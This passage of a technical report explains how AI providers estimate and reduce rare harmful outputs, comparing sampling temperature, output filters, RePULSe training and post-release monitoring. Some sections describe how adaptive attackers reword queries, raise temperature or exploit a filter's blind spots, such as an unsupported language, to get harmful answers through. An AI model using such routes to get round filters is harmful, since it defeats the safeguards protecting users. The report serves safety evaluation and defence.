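Ten scores are too few to distinguish between any of these. Detecting an index of 0.1 in a single model with 80% power would take about 785 scores above the threshold, or 15,700 queries if the threshold is the top 5%. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models would take about 1,570 scores from each. But a top-5% threshold includes more ordinary queries, whose scores may not follow the same curve as the rare ones.

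A provider can still check how much a forecast depends on these choices. It can refit the line with different numbers of top scores, try another transformation, and hold back the largest available set of queries to test the result. If the forecasts range from 0.4% to 86%, reporting only the middle estimate of 6.5% would be misleading.

### When the traffic changes

These methods also assume that deployed queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. In the worked example, if a new jailbreak with a risk of 50% spreads until it makes up one message in 100,000 and the other traffic stays the same, the tail rate rises from 1.3 to 6.3 per million.

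Schwarzer and Niekum offer a way to account for limited changes in traffic. If queries above any high risk level become at most ρ times as common, the provider can forecast for ρ times the real volume. With ρ = 10 and a temperature of 1.2, one million queries would be equivalent to 28 million, with a worst-query risk of about 22%. The result is not a guaranteed upper limit because it doesn't account for noise in the fitted line.

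Choosing ρ is difficult. Before the jailbreak spread, one query in 2.4 billion had a risk of at least 50%. Afterward, one in 100,000 did, so the provider would have needed an allowance of about 24,000 and could not have predicted that number from the earlier traffic.

Users who adapt their queries cause a similar problem. The forecast treats n queries as independent draws, but someone looking for a harmful answer keeps the wording that came closest and changes it again. Even innocent rewordings can change a query's risk by orders of magnitude, so this search can reach very risky queries in far fewer attempts than the line predicts. The user can then send the riskiest one repeatedly.

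Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. A provider could make a separate forecast from complete attempts by skilled testers, counting each attempt as one draw, however many messages it contains. That forecast would apply only to attackers whose methods and persistence are similar to the testers'.

For ordinary traffic, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest risks after release. A provider could refit the line each week on a new random sample of queries and compare the forecast with the next week's measurements. Repeatedly low forecasts would suggest that the traffic has changed or that the tail is not straight. A random sample could still miss a jailbreak used in one message in a million, so the provider would also need to examine reported incidents and add similar queries to its tests.

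## Choosing a temperature and judging the choice

Samples and forecasts give a provider a range of possible tail rates at each temperature. To choose a temperature, the provider also has to decide how much harm it will tolerate and what the extra variety is worth. It can work in this order:

1. State a tolerated number of harmful outputs per day or year for each kind of harm.
2. Divide the traffic by use, such as stories, coding and medical questions.
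3. Estimate each use's tail rate at the intended temperature and at the highest one users can select.
4. Estimate how much variety the intended temperature adds over a lower one.
5. Compare a lower temperature with other ways of reducing the rate.
6. Choose the setting with the most useful variety among those for which even the upper estimate of the rate is within the limit.
7. Keep measuring after release, and decide in advance which results would reverse the choice.

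### Limits, uses and user settings

Dividing the tolerated number of harmful outputs by the number of messages gives the tail rate the model has to meet. The limits below are examples for a service with a billion messages a day.

| Kind of harm | Tolerated | Required tail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 a day | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dangerous medical advice | One a day | 10⁻⁹ |
| Instructions for a mass-casualty weapon | 1% chance of any in a year | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

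These limits are value judgments, and a provider that sets them after seeing the test results will be tempted to fit them to the rate it found. Counting answers cannot confirm the last rate, so the provider has to rely mainly on other safeguards for that harm, such as filters and restricted access.

The temperature a provider should test depends on whether users are seeking the harm. Bad medical advice reaches people who never change the settings, so for harms like this the provider should test with the mix of temperatures in its logs. Someone who wants a harmful answer will pick the setting most likely to produce it. Howard and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which changing only the decoding settings substantially raised the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained open models. For harms that people seek out, the provider should therefore test the highest temperature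 users can select.

To estimate variety, the provider should count the different ideas among answers of acceptable quality. It should also test prompts that ask for several answers at once. If only some positions in an answer need variety, selective sampling can use a high temperature only at those positions.

### Cooling or filtering: an example

Suppose a provider receives a billion messages a day, 0.1% of them are sensitive, and each sensitive message has a 10⁻⁵ chance of getting a harmful answer at T = 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is 10⁹ × 0.001 × 10⁻⁵, or ten a day. Suppose also that the provider tolerates one a month, or about 0.033 a day.

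The provider could lower the temperature to 0.7. The risk would then fall to (10⁻⁵)^(1/0.7), or 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, if it follows the 1/T law. The provider could instead keep T = 1 and add an output filter, a classifier that checks each answer and blocks harmful ones. In this example, the filter catches 99% of harmful answers.

| Option | Harmful outputs a day | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 10 | 2.4 hours |
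| T = 0.7 | 0.07 | 2 weeks |
| T = 1 with filter | 0.1 | 10 days |
| T = 1.3 with filter | 1.4 | 17 hours |
| T = 0.7 with filter | 0.0007 | 4 years |

Lowering the temperature and filtering reduce the rate by similar amounts, but filtering keeps the variety. In the example with twelve openings, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the effective number of options from 7.4 to 4.5. It can also make answers worse. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because lower values may cause looping or poorer results on complex math and reasoning.

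The filter's main drawback is false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless answers, it blocks a million a day across all traffic. Running it only on messages the provider recognizes as sensitive cuts this to 1,000, but then it misses any harm in the rest. Anthropic calls the blocking safeguards on its strongest models "intentionally broad" and is working to reduce their effect on users.

Both figures are hard to confirm. If a filter misses one of 100 harmful test answers, the exact 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so between 0.003 and 0.54 harmful answers could get through a day. To confirm the rate at T = 0.7 by counting, the provider would need about 42 million draws with no harmful answers.

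### When the assumptions change

The figure of 0.07 is for the case where every sensitive message carries the same risk. Lowering the temperature prevents fewer harmful outputs when a few risky messages lead to most of them. In each row of the next table, the model produces ten harmful outputs a day at T = 1. The calculation treats each answer as a choice between one harmful and one safe option.

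| Source of the ten harmful outputs | At T = 0.7 | At T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A million messages with a risk of 10⁻⁵ | 0.07 | 140 |
| 10,000 messages with a risk of 10⁻³ | 0.52 | 49 |
| 100 messages with a risk of 10% | 4.2 | 16 |
| Half from a million messages with equal risk, half from messages with a risk of 90% | 5.4 | 88 |

In the last row, the model's most likely answer to some messages is harmful, and lowering the temperature raises the chance of a harmful answer to those messages from 90% to 96%. At T = 1, the filter still leaves 0.1 harmful outputs a day in every row, provided it catches 99% of each kind. Using the filter at T = 0.7 leaves 0.0007 a day in the first row but 0.054 a day in the last, which exceeds the limit of one a month.

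A filter's misses can also cluster. Suppose it catches every harmful test answer except the 1% that are in a language it cannot process. If that language accounts for 20% of the harmful answers in real traffic, two a day get through instead of 0.1. A second filter with the same weakness would not help.

Clustered misses also help a persistent attacker. Someone who keeps sending a request with a risk of 10⁻⁵ would get a harmful answer past the filter about once in 10 million attempts if the misses were spread evenly. If the filter misses every harmful answer to that request, they would get one about once in 100,000 attempts.

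Some services draw several answers to each request. If a service draws eight and shows them all, the example produces 80 harmful outputs a day at T = 1, 0.58 at T = 0.7 and 0.8 with the filter. If it shows one of the eight at random, users still see ten a day at T = 1. Using a program to pick the most helpful-looking answer could raise that number toward 80, because a harmful answer may look more helpful than a refusal. A program that reliably rejects harmful answers would act as another filter.

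Dividing traffic by use introduces classification errors, which can cause sensitive messages to be answered at the wrong temperature. Suppose the provider answers sensitive messages at T = 0.7 and story requests at T = 1.3, but its software misclassifies 1% of the sensitive messages as story requests. Those 10,000 messages produce 1.4 harmful outputs a day, 20 times as many as the 990,000 that it classifies correctly.

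### Failures that repeat

At temperature zero, a given message leads to a failure either almost every time or almost never, except when the top tokens are nearly tied and rounding errors decide between them. An engineer who receives a complaint can usually reproduce the failure in one run, fix it and check the fix with another run. With sampling at a higher temperature, a failure that has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per run takes 100,000 runs on average to reproduce, and confirming a fix takes even more.

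Greedy decoding gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same message. If a post persuades 10,000 people to copy a question whose greedy answer is harmful, all 10,000 get that answer. If sampling instead gave a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁵, the expected number of harmful answers would be 0.1. Similarly, if the greedy answer to a question about a drug contained a wrong dose, every patient who asked in the same words would get that dose, and they could not catch the mistake by comparing answers.

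A provider can use greedy decoding to find these failures without using it in deployment. In the last row of the table, generating one greedy answer to each of a day's million sensitive messages would reveal about five or six failures. At the price in Broadwater's example, that would cost about $84 for a small model. If the repairs also worked for similar messages on later days, about 0.03 harmful outputs a day would remain at T = 0.7, just within the limit without a filter. That assumption is optimistic because the risk varies so much between rewordings. Refusal-gated decoding does not cover messages of this kind.

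### Training against rare outputs

Developers can also train a model to give harmful answers less often. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model, scores them with a reward model and adjusts their probabilities. It directly lowers a harmful answer's probability only when that answer is sampled. As the model improves, harmful answers appear less often, so training does less to suppress them.

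Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second model to produce the answers that the first one should avoid. The target for the second model is

$$\sigma(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\,e^{-\beta r(x)}$$

Here p is the current model, r(x) is the reward and β sets how strong the preference for low rewards is. This has the same form as the tilt that Dorman and colleagues used to find extreme texts. The method draws answers from the second model, reweights them toward the target and lowers their probability under the first model. Ordinary reward training continues at the same time, and the target changes as the first model improves.

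The clearest test used DistilGPT2, a small, old model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The output was so short that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability that it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then barely changed it. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

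They then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs, especially where bad outputs were rarest, even though it made half as many updates to the model. Models trained with RePULSe also seemed to resist optimized attacks better, but that test covered only ten prompts.

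These results leave much open about deployed models. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model on 10,000 or 50,000 answers, too few to measure a rate of one in a million. They used the same reward model to train the models and to identify bad test answers, so some of the gain could reflect better scores rather than better answers. When they let models move further from their starting point, ordinary training with twice as many passes over the data did better than RePULSe. They also expect the second model to have little to learn from when the main model rarely gives bad answers, and well-trained commercial models rarely do. The second model is trained to be harmful, so a developer would have to keep it from leaking.

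The effect of such training depends on temperature. If training makes a harmful answer 100 times rarer at T = 1, then under the 1/T law the answer becomes about 720 times rarer at T = 0.7 but only about 35 times rarer at T = 1.3. A provider that trains a model at T = 1 and then raises the temperature loses part of the benefit.

### What providers let users set

Customers of several recent commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. The table summarizes OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and Google's guide for two Gemini models.

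| Models | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported unless the customer turns reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5 | Customers should leave it out; some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored; later generations will return an error |

The same restrictions apply to top-p and, at Anthropic and Google, to top-k. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models, the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any non-default temperature or top-p. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* confirms that Google's business platform also ignores custom values.

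For these models, the company sets the temperature, and customers can only decide whether the result suits them. This prevents attackers from raising the temperature, but it also prevents customers such as hospitals from lowering it. Outside testers also cannot measure how the risk changes with temperature or extrapolate from higher settings.

Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a request for T = 0 and answers at Google's own temperature setting without returning an error, which can mislead a tester. Google advises customers who want more consistent answers to write explicit system instructions. These instructions can make one answer more likely, but they do not turn sampling into greedy decoding.

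None of these guides gives the temperature the company used in its safety tests. Readers have to look for it in the system card, the document where a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. If the card omits the temperature, readers cannot tell whether the reported rates apply to the answers customers get.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model runs with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and a declined request comes back with a label for the policy area. The customer can have another model retry the request. For Claude Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The rate of rare harmful outputs for the whole service has to include the substitute's answers, because the substitute receives the requests that the classifiers flagged as riskiest.

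### Measuring after release

Suppose the provider in the example chooses T = 0.7 without a filter and expects 0.07 harmful outputs a day, or about one every two weeks. It could decide in advance to reverse the choice if reviewers confirm three or more harmful outputs in a week. The chance of that in any given week is about 1.5% if the estimate is right and 88% if the true rate is ten times higher. These figures assume that the judge screens all sensitive traffic and misses nothing.

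A filter gives an earlier warning. In the example, it blocks about ten harmful answers a day at T = 1, so a doubling would show within a few days. The harmful answers that get past it are still too rare to show a trend. Monitoring after delivery also helps with measurement, although it cannot stop an answer from reaching the user. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior in this way.

The provider should also repeat the estimate whenever the model, the sampling software or the system prompt changes. A customer may not notice such a change. For example, Google deprecated the sampling settings on July 21, 2026, and on October 8 it began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An application that had set a low temperature on the older model would presumably keep running without an error, but at a temperature its developer did not choose.

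### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who receives a claim such as "fewer than one harmful output in a million" should ask for the following before accepting it.

| Evidence | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The definition of harm, the judge's instructions, and its errors on answers labeled by people | A judge that catches one harmful answer in five makes the rate look five times too low |
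| The numbers of queries, answers, flagged cases and confirmed cases, including runs that the tester discarded | A million answers to 1,000 queries may look like a million independent trials |
| Production logs showing the temperature, truncation rule and system prompt | The test used greedy decoding, or the service ignored the requested setting |
| The source and dates of the queries | The traffic has changed since the test |
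| Greedy failures, and the share of harm from the riskiest queries | The provider applied the 1/T law to an average and overestimated the benefit of cooling |
| Rates before and after filtering, with the filter's misses sorted by language and topic | The filter misses one kind of harm almost completely |
| The number of answers drawn per request, and the rate for any substitute model | The rate covers only part of what users receive |
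| For an extrapolated rate, the method's past errors and its results under other assumptions | The figure depends on the chosen curve |
| The upper end of the interval, next to the tolerated number | Only the middle estimate meets the limit |

The reviewer can also run a small test. The provider uses its estimation method to pick queries that should each have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer at the deployed settings. The reviewer draws 10,000 answers to each query from the live service and has people check the ones the judge flags. If the estimates are right, each query should produce about 10 harmful answers, and a count below 4 or above 17 would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If many queries fall outside that range, the settings, the judge or the estimation method is wrong, and the provider should find out which before anyone relies on its figures for rarer harms.
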